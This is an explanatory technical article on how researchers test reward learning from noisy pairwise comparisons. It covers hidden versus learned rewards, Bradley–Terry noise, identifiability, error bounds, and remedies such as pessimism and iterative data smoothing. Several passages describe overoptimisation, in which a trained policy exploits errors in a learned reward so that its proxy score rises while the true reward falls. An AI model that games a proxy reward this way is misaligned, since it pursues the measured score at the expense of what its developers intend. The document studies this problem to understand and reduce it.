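# Recovering a hidden reward from noisy pairwise preferences: what small controlled experiments show

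## How the experiments are set up

Preference learning means estimating what people value from their choices between options. Its best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune language models to give answers that people like. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward function, a rule that gives each answer a score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. Finally, they train the model to produce high-scoring answers, so errors in the reward function can affect the model's behaviour.

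Developers ask for comparisons because choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Comparing also tends to be more reliable than scoring. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each of 100 people per task to score or compare. When people estimated the distances between pairs of cities, 46% of the orderings implied by their estimates were wrong, compared with 17% when they only picked the longer distance. Picking also cut the median time for the task from 305 seconds to 84. The gap in errors was much smaller for rating advertising taglines, where no correct answer exists and the researchers counted disagreements between people instead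 (31% for scoring, 29% for comparing). But a comparison carries at most one bit of information, much less than a score between 0 and 100 can, so comparing is better only when its error rate is low enough to make up for that.

Nobody can look up the true reward behind human labels. If a fitted reward function ranks a long answer above a short, correct one, the annotators may have made mistakes, the fit may have gone wrong, or people may really like long answers, and it is often impossible to tell which from the labels alone. Researchers therefore write a reward function themselves, use it to label the comparisons, and withhold it from the learner. This function is the hidden reward, or true reward. The learner's estimate of it is the learned reward, or proxy. Since the experimenter knows both, they can measure the difference between them.

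### From a hidden reward to a scored policy

Suppose one prompt has three answers, A, B and C, with hidden rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Real experiments use many more options, but three are enough to work through every step by hand.

Giving each answer a single fixed reward is a strong assumption. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists several ways people depart from it: their preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and combine several qualities into one judgement. On complex questions, people can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of rewards to the three answers can produce.

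Next the experimenter samples pairs of options, usually from the reference policy. A policy assigns a probability to each available option (for a language model, each possible answer to a prompt), and the reference policy is the model before preference training. The choice of pairs determines the coverage of the data, meaning how well the compared options represent those the trained policy will later choose. For example, if no pair contains C, the labels provide no information about C.

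A simulated annotator then labels each pair. In the simplest version it always picks the option with the higher hidden reward. Many experiments instead draw the label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ((r(a) − r(b))/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the hidden reward, σ is the logistic function, and τ is the noise temperature. The difference r(a) − r(b) is the margin of the comparison. With τ = 1, A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with the same probability because only the margin matters, and A beats C with probability 0.881. A's probability of beating B rises to 0.881 with τ = 0.5 and falls to 0.622 with τ = 2. The labels become error-free as τ approaches zero and approach coin tosses as τ grows.

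Experimenters can add a second kind of noise by reversing each generated label with a fixed probability ε, called the flip rate. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that a wins, then a is recorded as the winner with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. A flip rate of 0.1 lowers A's recorded win rate against C from 0.881 to 0.805, and against B from 0.731 to 0.685. Flips, like careless clicks, are equally likely on easy and hard comparisons, whereas Bradley–Terry errors occur mostly on close ones.

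The learner receives the pairs and the labels and nothing else. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), for example, the agent has no access to the models that generate its labels, either in pretraining or in deployment. It fits a learned reward r̂ by minimising the logistic loss over n comparisons:

L(r̂) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser))

The loss is small when r̂ scores the recorded winner well above the recorded loser. If r̂ scores A one point above B, a label in which A wins adds 0.313 to the sum and a label in which B wins adds 1.313. Even a perfect estimate therefore has some loss on noisy labels, and the fit has to balance the labels in which A wins against those in which B wins.

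The learned reward now serves as the target for training a policy π. Left to maximise r̂ alone, the policy may drift towards answers that score well only because r̂ is wrong about them. The usual training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r̂(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's answers y. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The objective subtracts β for each nat of divergence. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and the learned reward equals the hidden one. The reference policy gets an average reward of 1 with no penalty, so its objective is 1. A policy that always answers A gets a reward of 2 at a divergence of log 3,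 or 1.10 nats. With β = 0.5 its objective is 1.45, which is better than the reference policy's. With β = 1 its objective is 0.90, which is worse, and the best policy lies between the two.

Some experiments replace part of this sequence. In best-of-N, the experimenter draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without training the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons with a classification loss and fits no separate reward model.

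The last step is to score the policy with the hidden reward. For example, an unlucky batch of labels might produce learned rewards of 1.0 for A, 1.4 for B and 0 for C, and training under a weak penalty might then yield a policy that always answers B. The average learned reward would rise from 0.8 under the reference policy to 1.4, while the average hidden reward would stay at 1. A researcher with human labels would see only the change in learned reward. If the learned reward keeps rising with further training while the hidden reward falls, the policy is in overoptimisation. A natural baseline is a policy trained directly on the hidden reward, and *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) divides its results by that policy's return.

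The symbols vary between papers, so readers can easily mistake one parameter for another. Liu and colleagues write τ for the penalty strength. Lee and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of the noise temperature, so a larger β means less noisy labels.

### Three kinds of testbed

The smallest testbeds are either tabular, with a short list of options, or linear, with options described by a few numerical features. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, a 2025 study of how training code should compute the KL penalty, uses a typical tabular testbed. It has 100 options with rewards drawn from a normal distribution, and the study repeats every experiment 100 times. Because the rewards are known, researchers can compute the exact direction of improvement at every step and see any shortfall in an approximate method. In a linear testbed, an option's reward is a weighted sum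 of its features, and fitting the weights to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

Such small problems let an experimenter vary one cause of error at a time. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) places actions at the corners of a cube and uses two parameters. One sets how often the data compare actions on opposite faces, and the other sets the size of a reward component shared by all actions. Varying the first parameter shows what happens when the data seldom compare the actions that matter, even though the learner has the correct form of reward function. These testbeds leave out most of the difficulty of real reward learning. If an experimenter generates rewards from a linear formula and then fits a linear formula, the learner is guaranteed to be able to represent the true reward. A table of 100 unrelated options also doesn't test generalisation.

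Experiments on simulated control tasks add neural networks and long sequences of actions. The learner plays a video game or moves a robot in a physics simulator, and the task's own reward formula serves as the hidden reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such tasks to test a method meant for human annotators. People watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices while the agent trained on the network's current estimate of the reward. For comparison, a program replaced the people in other runs. It looked up the true reward of both clips and always chose the one with the higher reward.

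In the standard versions of the robotics tasks, an episode can end when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn that falling is bad without any label. To keep the reward hidden, Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the comparisons.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels brought the agent close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated labels, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels on the robotics tasks were typically between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones. They were clearly better on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because people were told to favour clips in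 which the robot stood upright. The human results come from a single run per task, so small differences between human and simulated labels are weak evidence.

The 2017 experiments used simulated labels without errors, so they tested how well an agent can learn from few comparisons but not how well it copes with incorrect ones. The fitting procedure did assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 0.05 because a random answer is right half the time. Lee and colleagues later built a benchmark around simulated annotators that err in several ways, and its design is still in use. For example, *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) draws labels from a Bradley–Terry model and then flips some of them, along with three other disturbances. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tests several kinds of label noise on a simulated lunar lander.

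Control tasks do not resemble language tasks. Their rewards are usually short formulas over quantities such as distance and speed, whereas the quality of an essay has no such formula. The agent also commonly starts from random behaviour, but a language model starts out competent. The KL penalty exists largely to preserve that competence, so we can learn little about the penalty from an experiment without a good reference policy.

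For language models, experimenters need a hidden reward that can score any text, so they use another trained model, called a gold reward model. An early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used a classifier of review sentiment in place of human labellers in one set of experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced annotators with a large reward model because human labels cost too much for the number of measurements needed.

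*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows the scale of recent experiments. Its gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and its learned reward models have 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off into 300,000 comparisons. When they sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, compared with an average of 21.9% over the three pairs in the three-answer example. They then measured the gold reward from best-of-N and from reweighting the sampled answers towards those with a high learned reward, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. Neither procedure updates a language model's weights, and the researchers leave tests with policy training to future work.

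A gold reward model is itself fitted to approximate human preferences, so the hidden reward is not certain to mean anything to people. Its mistakes count as the truth within the experiment, so if it overrates long answers, a learner that does the same is scored as correct. It may also be easier to imitate than a person would be, since the learner is a similar kind of neural network. The compute needed to run such models also limits how often an experiment can be repeated. An experimenter with 100 options can rerun the experiment a hundred times and compute averages exactly, but with a language model the average reward and the KL divergence usually have to be estimated from samples of text.

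## What can be recovered about a reward from comparisons

Even with unlimited labels for every pair of answers, a learner would know only how often each answer beats each of the others. Two reward functions that produce the same win rates fit the labels equally well, so no method can choose between them from the labels. Comparisons can therefore only narrow the reward down to the set of functions that produce the observed win rates.

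Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat it as harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the application. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, similarly call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels from it are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the hidden one.

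### Shift and scale

Adding 100 to every reward in the three-answer example gives 102, 101 and 100. The margins stay the same, and so do the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The constant can also differ between prompts, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. A learned reward of 5 for an answer about algebra and 3 for one about cooking therefore doesn't mean the algebra answer is better. This does no harm in training, since the constant shifts every policy's average reward for that prompt by the same amount.

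Doubling every reward doubles the margins, but if τ doubles too, the win rates stay the same. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with τ = 2 give the same win rates as 2, 1 and 0 with τ = 1. The labels therefore determine the scale of the reward only relative to the noise. The usual logistic loss contains no τ, so a model trained with it learns an estimate of r/τ. If the hidden rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and τ is 2, unlimited labels lead to learned rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. An experimenter has to correct for shift and scale before comparing learned and hidden rewards, or a perfect fit will look wrong.

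The reward's scale also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. Maximising E[r/τ] − β KL gives the same policy as maximising E[r] − βτ KL, so when τ = 2, a penalty strength of 0.5 on the scaled reward r/τ has the same effect as a strength of 1 on the hidden reward r. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, avoids this by fixing the permitted divergence instead of β, so that the best policy doesn't depend on the reward's scale.

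### What noise reveals

If answer A has a higher hidden reward than B, and B a higher one than C, a simulated annotator that never errs always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Raising A's reward from 2 to 10 changes none of these labels. Error-free comparisons therefore provide ordinal information (which answer is better) but no cardinal information (how much better it is).

Bradley–Terry noise makes the two cases distinguishable because it reverses close pairs more often than distant ones. With τ = 1, the win rates are:

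| Comparison | Rewards 2, 1, 0 | Rewards 10, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.731 | 0.99988 |
| B beats C | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| A beats C | 0.881 | 0.99995 |

In 10,000 comparisons of A and B, B wins about 2,700 times in the first case and about once in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of winning equal the reward gap, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes, so the learner can convert a win rate p into a margin:

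(r(a) − r(b))/τ = log(p/(1 − p))

A win rate of 0.731 gives a reward margin of 1, and 0.881 gives a margin of 2. Labels with errors can therefore reveal more about the reward than error-free labels, which show only which option has the higher reward.

This takes many labels when the margin is large. With rewards of 10 and 1, 10,000 comparisons have a 29% chance of containing no reversal, and the labels for that pair then put no upper limit on the margin. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) derives an error bound for the margin that shows the same difficulty. Its denominator is roughly p(1 − p), which is 0.197 at a margin of 1 and 0.00012 at a margin of 9.

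Sun and colleagues also argue that for language models the order of the rewards is enough, without their sizes, because the aim is to choose a good answer and any reward function with the right order chooses the same one. This is true of best-of-N but not of training with a KL penalty, where the size of a gain in reward determines whether it outweighs the penalty for divergence. In the three-answer example with β = 1, always answering A was worse than the reference policy. If the rewards are changed to 10, 1 and 0, which keeps the answers in the same order, always answering A has an objective of 8.90, against 3.67 for the reference policy.

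Skalse and colleagues work out what comparisons determine in tasks with many steps, where the annotator compares trajectories (sequences of states and actions) by their total reward, with later rewards discounted. If the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known temperature, and the annotator compares trajectory fragments of every length, unlimited labels determine the reward of every possible step exactly. This includes the additive constant, because the annotator can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a total of zero. If the annotator compares only complete trajectories, the labels do not rule out changes that move reward between steps and shift every trajectory's total by the same amount.

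Error-free labels determine much less about the reward than noisy ones. In some tasks, they are consistent with any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are sufficient for computing a best policy in a fixed environment, but that error-free comparisons are not, because knowing only the order of trajectories isn't enough to choose a policy when outcomes are random. Preferences between gambles over trajectories would reveal the relative sizes of the differences in reward, even without noise.

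Knox and colleagues give a simple example of the failure. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action averages 0.5, so it is the better choice. If the win is worth 9 instead of 11, the risky action averages −0.5 and the safe one is better. In both cases, an error-free annotator who compares outcomes by their summed reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so no number of such labels can identify the best policy.

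With τ = 1, Bradley–Terry noise would make the two prizes distinguishable in principle, but the annotator would prefer safety to winning only once in about 60,000 comparisons for a prize of 11 and once in about 8,100 for a prize of 9. A thousand labels would probably contain no reversal in either case. A noisier annotator is more useful here. With τ = 10, the annotator prefers winning to safety 75.0% of the time for a prize of 11 and 71.1% for a prize of 9, and a thousand labels would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

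Even with noise, comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, because it raises both totals by the same amount. This is one of the problems that Knox and colleagues describe. In a maze where each step has a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the goal, the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal forever. Such a shift is harmless when a policy gives one answer to each prompt, but not when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is partly why experimenters such as Christiano and colleagues make every episode the same length.

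They propose modelling people as comparing regret, meaning how far the decisions in each segment fall short of the best ones. If annotators do this, their labels identify the best policies even when they contain no errors. In the gambling example, annotators would prefer the risky action to the safe one when the prize is 11, even after a loss. The regret model also predicted the choices of Mechanical Turk workers in a simple delivery game better than summed reward did. But it assumes that annotators can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in fields they don't know well.

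### When the assumed noise is wrong

Converting win rates to margins depends on the logistic curve. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 10, 1 and 0, and the win rates follow that curve, but a learner assumes the noise is normally distributed. From the A–B and B–C comparisons, it would infer that the gap between A and B is about six times the gap between B and C, although the true ratio is nine. The inferred order is still right, but the estimated size of a large gap depends on how rare the learner assumes very unlikely errors to be.

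The comparisons of A with C could expose the mistake, because the A–C gap has to equal the sum of the other two. Under the normal assumption, C should beat A about once in 100,000 comparisons, but it actually wins about once in 22,000. Kallus uses the same requirement to prove, more generally, that unlimited comparisons can determine the reward up to shift and scale even if the learner doesn't know the curve that turns gaps into win rates. This requires that the same curve apply to every pair and that the gaps between available answers cover the range finely enough. Three answers are too few, because some increasing curve would give rewards of 3, 1 and 0 the same three win rates as 10, 1 and 0.

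Kallus also tested how assuming the wrong curve affects a trained policy. In a simulation with 10 actions and 1,000 labelled pairs, he gradually changed the true curve from a logistic one to one that is nearly flat for small gaps, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. DPO, which assumes a logistic curve, did well when the true curve was logistic, but its policies earned less hidden reward as the true curve moved away from that shape. One of his methods that estimates the curve from the data did best throughout.

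*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) also proposes learning the curve, by fitting an increasing function to the observed win rates. In the simulations of *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), estimates that also assumed no particular noise distribution were less biased than Bradley–Terry estimates when the noise was not standard logistic, but in most cases more biased when it was.

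These methods still assume that one curve applies to every pair. If the noise can take a different form for each pair, a learner cannot infer anything about preferences from choices, not even their order. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) restate this known result from choice theory in *Time Will Tell*. For example, suppose that A seems better to an annotator by 4 points on 40% of occasions, and B seems better by 1 point on the other 60%. B wins most comparisons, but A is better by 1 point on average. A learner who assumes symmetric noise would conclude that B has the higher reward.

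Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can help if people decide faster when the difference seems larger to them at that moment. Under their test, the analyst concludes that B is better only if, at every deadline, B is at least as likely as A to have won by then. In the example, A's large wins would come quickly and B's narrow wins slowly, so A would lead at early deadlines and the analyst would draw no conclusion. If the noise is symmetric, choices alone show which option is better in each pair that people compared, and response times can also show this for some pairs that nobody compared. If the noise has the same form for every pair, response times can also predict the win rates of such pairs.

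According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), response times should be most useful for strong preferences, where nearly all the choices go the same way and so give little information about strength. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used simulated response times to rank comparisons by strength, and matched the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit using only 61–83% as much data. However, their simulation assumed a link between speed and strength. On comparisons of language-model answers by 227 crowdworkers, response times worked poorly, possibly because the workers also had to answer other questions about each pair. Agreement between annotators was a better signal of strength, and raised the score on a separate benchmark for reward models by 3 percentage points.

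Most learners have only the choices and fit a Bradley–Terry model anyway. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what such a fit recovers when the data violate the model, as they can if labels are randomly flipped or come from annotators with different preferences. It shows that the expected loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between each pair's true and fitted win rates, weighted by how often the data compare that pair. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the learner can represent the true reward, minimizing this loss gives the correct win rate for every compared pair. Otherwise, it gives the closest win rates that the learner's reward functions can produce, with closeness depending on which pairs the experimenter chose to compare.

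Changing how often each pair is compared can reverse the ranking, even when the preferences stay the same. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain each pair equally often, the fit gives all three answers the same reward. If A–B and B–C comparisons are each ten times as common as C–A comparisons, the fitted rewards are about 1.26, 0.63 and 0, ranking A first. The model then predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, although A loses 70% of those comparisons. If C–A comparisons are instead ten times as common as each of the others, C ranks first and A last.

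### Measures of success

Researchers use several measures of how well a learner has done:

- **Error in reward gaps** compares r̂(a) − r̂(b) with r(a) − r(b), after a correction for scale if the learner doesn't know τ.
- **Rank correlation** measures how well the learned order of all the options matches the hidden order. Kendall's version is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.
- **Held-out pair accuracy** is the share of new pairs in which the learned reward picks the right winner.
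- **Hidden reward earned by the policy** is the average hidden reward of the answers that the trained policy gives.

Pair accuracy can measure how often the learned reward picks the option with the higher hidden reward, or how often it picks the option preferred in a new noisy label. Against new noisy labels, even a perfect learned reward would score only 78% in the three-answer example with τ = 1, and 66% in Aouad and colleagues' experiment. An accuracy of 70% on such labels would therefore be below the maximum in the first case and above it in the second.

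The four measures are related. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a learned reward orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the margin. But averages over many pairs can hide the errors that matter most to a policy. Suppose 100 answers have hidden rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and the policy always gives the answer with the highest learned reward. Three possible learned rewards give very different results:

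| Learned reward | Mean absolute gap error | Kendall rank correlation | Pair accuracy (hidden order) | Hidden reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, except that the worst answer scores 100 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 98% | 0 |
| Right order but distorted gaps (r²/99) | 8.5 | 1 | 100% | 99 |
| Best answer correct, the other 99 in reverse order | 66.3 | −0.96 | 2% | 99 |

The first learned reward has the smallest gap error but leads to the worst possible policy, because the policy always chooses the one answer that this reward badly overrates. The damage depends on how strongly the policy optimizes the learned reward. In best-of-4 from a uniform reference policy, the overrated answer is among the four draws only about 4% of the time. The third learned reward gets nearly every pair wrong but leads to a perfect policy, because it ranks the best answer first and the policy always chooses that answer.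 It would do badly in best-of-4, where all four draws usually come from the other 99 answers.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose another measure, the correlation between the absolute sizes of the hidden and learned gaps. It doesn't depend on shift or scale, and it measures how well the learned reward captures size separately from whether it gets the order right. It can't be used alone, because a learned reward that reverses every preference but gets every size right still scores a perfect 1.

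## Estimating the reward from a limited number of comparisons

With a limited number of labels, the learner can estimate each win rate only roughly, and it may have only one label or none for some pairs. The resulting errors vary greatly from pair to pair. A policy that maximises the learned reward can choose the option with the largest error.

### The error in one reward gap

Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the learned reward under which the recorded labels are most probable. When the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, this means minimising the logistic loss. Take a single pair with τ = 1, and let g = r̂(a) − r̂(b) be the learned gap. Let y be 1 if a won the comparison and 0 if b won. As g changes, the loss from this comparison has the slope:

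σ(g) − y

Gradient descent, the usual fitting method, changes g by a small step size times y − σ(g), the difference between the label and the predicted probability. If g = 2, the model predicts that a wins with probability 0.881. A win for a raises g by 0.119 times the step size, and a win for b lowers it by 0.881 times the step size, about seven times as far. If the hidden gap is also 2, wins for a are about seven times as common, so the changes cancel on average.

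After M comparisons of the pair, the movements cancel exactly when σ(g) equals a's share of the wins. This share varies around the true probability p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/M). A small error in the share produces an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the log-odds, and the fitted gap is the log-odds. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the gap:

√(p(1 − p)/M) × 1/(p(1 − p)) = 1/√(M p(1 − p))

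For 100 comparisons of one pair, the results are:

| Hidden gap | Win probability of the better option | Standard error | Error as a share of the gap | Chance that the worse option never wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.23 | 23% | below 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.31 | 15% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.75 | 19% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 2.0 | 34% | 78% |

The worse option rarely wins when the gap is large, so measuring a gap of 4 to within 0.23 would take about 1,100 comparisons. The formula also underestimates the error for large gaps, because it is accurate only when both options win several times. If the worse option never wins, the fitted gap is infinite.

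An intermediate option helps estimate a large gap in reward. Suppose two options have rewards 4 apart and a third lies halfway between them. Comparing the third option 50 times with each of the others gives a standard error of 0.62 for the full gap, instead of 0.75 from 100 direct comparisons. It also cuts the chance of an infinite estimate from 16% to below 1%.

### Coverage when rewards are linear

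In a linear testbed, the reward gap between two options is θ·x, where θ is the list of feature weights and x is the difference between the options' features. The gradient of the loss is (σ(θ·x) − y)x, so each label moves the estimated weights only along x. If the two options in every pair have the same length, the labels provide no information about the weight on length.

Liu and colleagues give the information from one comparison as p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Inverting the sum of this over all comparisons gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights. For example, suppose length and accuracy both have a true weight of 1, and the answers differ by one unit of length only in 990 comparisons and by one unit of accuracy only in 10. The standard error is then 0.07 for the length weight and 0.71 for the accuracy weight. If the longer answer were always more accurate by the same number of units, the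 data would determine only the sum of the two weights.

An experimenter who can choose the pairs should therefore pick options whose features differ a lot, but not so much that the winner is nearly certain. With a single feature, the best pair has a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better option wins 92% of the time.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general bound on the error. With k features and n comparisons, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

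‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ C √((k + log(1/δ))/n)

Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, so the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over the compared pairs. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The constant C is larger when the rewards can differ more, because comparisons with near-certain outcomes provide little information.

Because this is an average, it can hide a large error on a rarely compared pair. Zhu and colleagues construct a case where such an error ruins the policy. It has four options and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1:

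| Option | Features | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between options 1 and 2, and the remaining one is between options 2 and 3. Option 2 wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy usually chooses option 1 or 2 instead of option 4, losing at least 1 point of reward. As n grows, the root-mean-square error goes to zero, but the expected loss never falls below 0.1.

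Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means valuing each option at the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. With v as the difference in features between an option and a baseline option, its pessimistic value is:

θ̂·v − c √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v/n)

The constant c sets how much doubt to allow for. With option 3 as the baseline, the term subtracted for option 1 stays close to c as n grows, because only one comparison gives information about the first feature. The term for option 4 is c/√(n − 1), which shrinks towards zero. Option 4 differs from option 3 in the same way that option 1 differs from option 2, so the data cover this difference well. A pessimistic learner with a large enough c will therefore choose option 4 once n is large, even though no comparison includes it.

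In general, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as long as the data cover the best policy's choices, even if they don't cover the bad options. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They simulated the four-option example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The error over compared pairs fell as the theory predicts, but only the pessimistic policy approached the best reward.

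Zhu and colleagues designed this example to make the ordinary fit fail, with options 2 and 3 compared only once however much data the experimenter collects. If the experimenter instead drew pairs with fixed probabilities, every pair would accumulate comparisons, and the ordinary fit would eventually recover the reward. The example is a better guide to problems with far more options than comparisons, such as choosing among possible answers from a language model. The pessimistic value is hard to compute for a neural network, but they argue that keeping the policy close to the reference policy, as the KL penalty does, offers similar protection.

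### An option compared only once

The same researchers, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, examined the rare comparison more closely a year later in *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024). In their example, option A has a hidden reward of 1, and options B and C have rewards of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B and only one of A with C. C wins that one comparison with probability 0.27.

When C wins, the loss from that label is 0.313 if the learned reward puts C ahead of A by 1, 0.0067 if the lead is 5, and 0.00005 if it is 10. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and C appears in no other comparison that could offset this. The fitted gap therefore grows without limit, and a policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses C. When A wins, the gap grows without limit in the other direction. The policy is then correct, but the model predicts that A always beats C, although A's true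 win rate against C is 73%.

With more options, this kind of mistake becomes almost certain. If each of ten options with a reward of 0 is compared with A once, the chance that at least one beats A is 96%.

Stopping the fit early reduces the damage. Starting from equal rewards, a single step of gradient descent gives each option a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. If A wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with B and loses its only comparison with C, these differences are 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B, so A still ranks first. This may help explain why developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data. But the sizes of these rewards depend on how often each option appears, so they may be far from the hidden ones.

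Iterative Data Smoothing allows longer training by changing the labels as well as the rewards. After each pass, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

y ← (1 − κ)y + κσ(r̂(a) − r̂(b))

Here κ is a step size between 0 and 1. The labels start at 0 or 1 and move to values in between, called soft labels. The A–C comparison makes up only a thousandth of the data, so each pass barely changes its reward gap. Its label moves much faster and soon matches the prediction. The slope of the loss is then zero, so the gap stops growing. For A and B, the rewards move much faster than the labels, so the gap gets close to the observed log-odds before the labels change much.

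Suppose again that A wins 731 times against B and loses to C. With a reward step size of 1 and κ = 0.01, the rewards settle at about 0.46 for A, 0.06 for C and −0.52 for B. The gap between A and B is 0.98, close to the true value of 1, and A ranks first.

The estimate of C's reward has stayed near its starting value because there is too little data to move it. If C were really worth 5, it would probably win its one comparison with A, so the data would look the same and the fit would still rank A first. Pessimism and soft labels both protect against bad options that win by luck, but they also miss good options that rarely appear in the data.

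The paper's guarantee for well-compared pairs holds only for a limited training time. In the simplified equations behind the guarantee, every gap eventually returns to zero and every label to one-half. The example above applies the published update rule directly, so its gaps don't fade this way.

The experimental evidence is limited. In a test with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options, the smoothed fit led to the best policy when the KL penalty was weak, but the ordinary and pessimistic fits led to overoptimisation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that pessimism failed because they had set no upper limit on the rewards. They ran this test with only one random seed and note that the results depend heavily on which labels are drawn.

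They also tested the method on language models, with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and learned reward models of 125 million to 3 billion. The ordinary fit began to worsen on new comparisons after one or two passes, but the smoothed fit kept improving. The gold reward kept rising when they trained a policy on the smoothed reward, but fell after a few thousand steps when they used the ordinary one. However, κ was 0.7 in these runs, so after two passes the original label made up only 9% of the current one. The theory relies on labels changing slowly for pairs that have been compared many times, so it does not explain this result.

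### More information from each comparison

Another way to reduce the error is to learn more from each question, for example by asking annotators to rank several answers. Zhu and colleagues simulated 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine options. They found that fitting the probability of the whole ranking gave smaller errors than splitting it into pairs, especially with nine options.

An experimenter can also record how strong each preference seems. ResponseRank, which Kaufmann and colleagues tested with simulated response times, ranks comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest. It ranks them separately within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons, because some people are slower than others. It then adds a dummy comparison with a reward gap of zero at the bottom and fits the probability of the whole order.

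For example, if the learned reward favours the recorded winners of two comparisons by 2 and by 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two labels a joint probability of 0.64, whatever the response times. ResponseRank gives a probability of 0.49 if the annotator was faster on the comparison with the gap of 2, and 0.22 if the annotator was slower. Training therefore tends to widen the gaps for fast choices relative to slow ones.

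Kaufmann and colleagues measured the data savings in simulations with 100 runs per setting. They used two models of human choice, both with error rates of about 8%, and multiplied the response times in each group by a random factor to imitate differences in speed between people. Performance dropped when they shuffled the response times, so most of the gain came from the timing information rather than the form of the loss. A method that assumed an exact formula linking response time to the reward gap did worse than the ordinary fit because it ignored these differences in speed.

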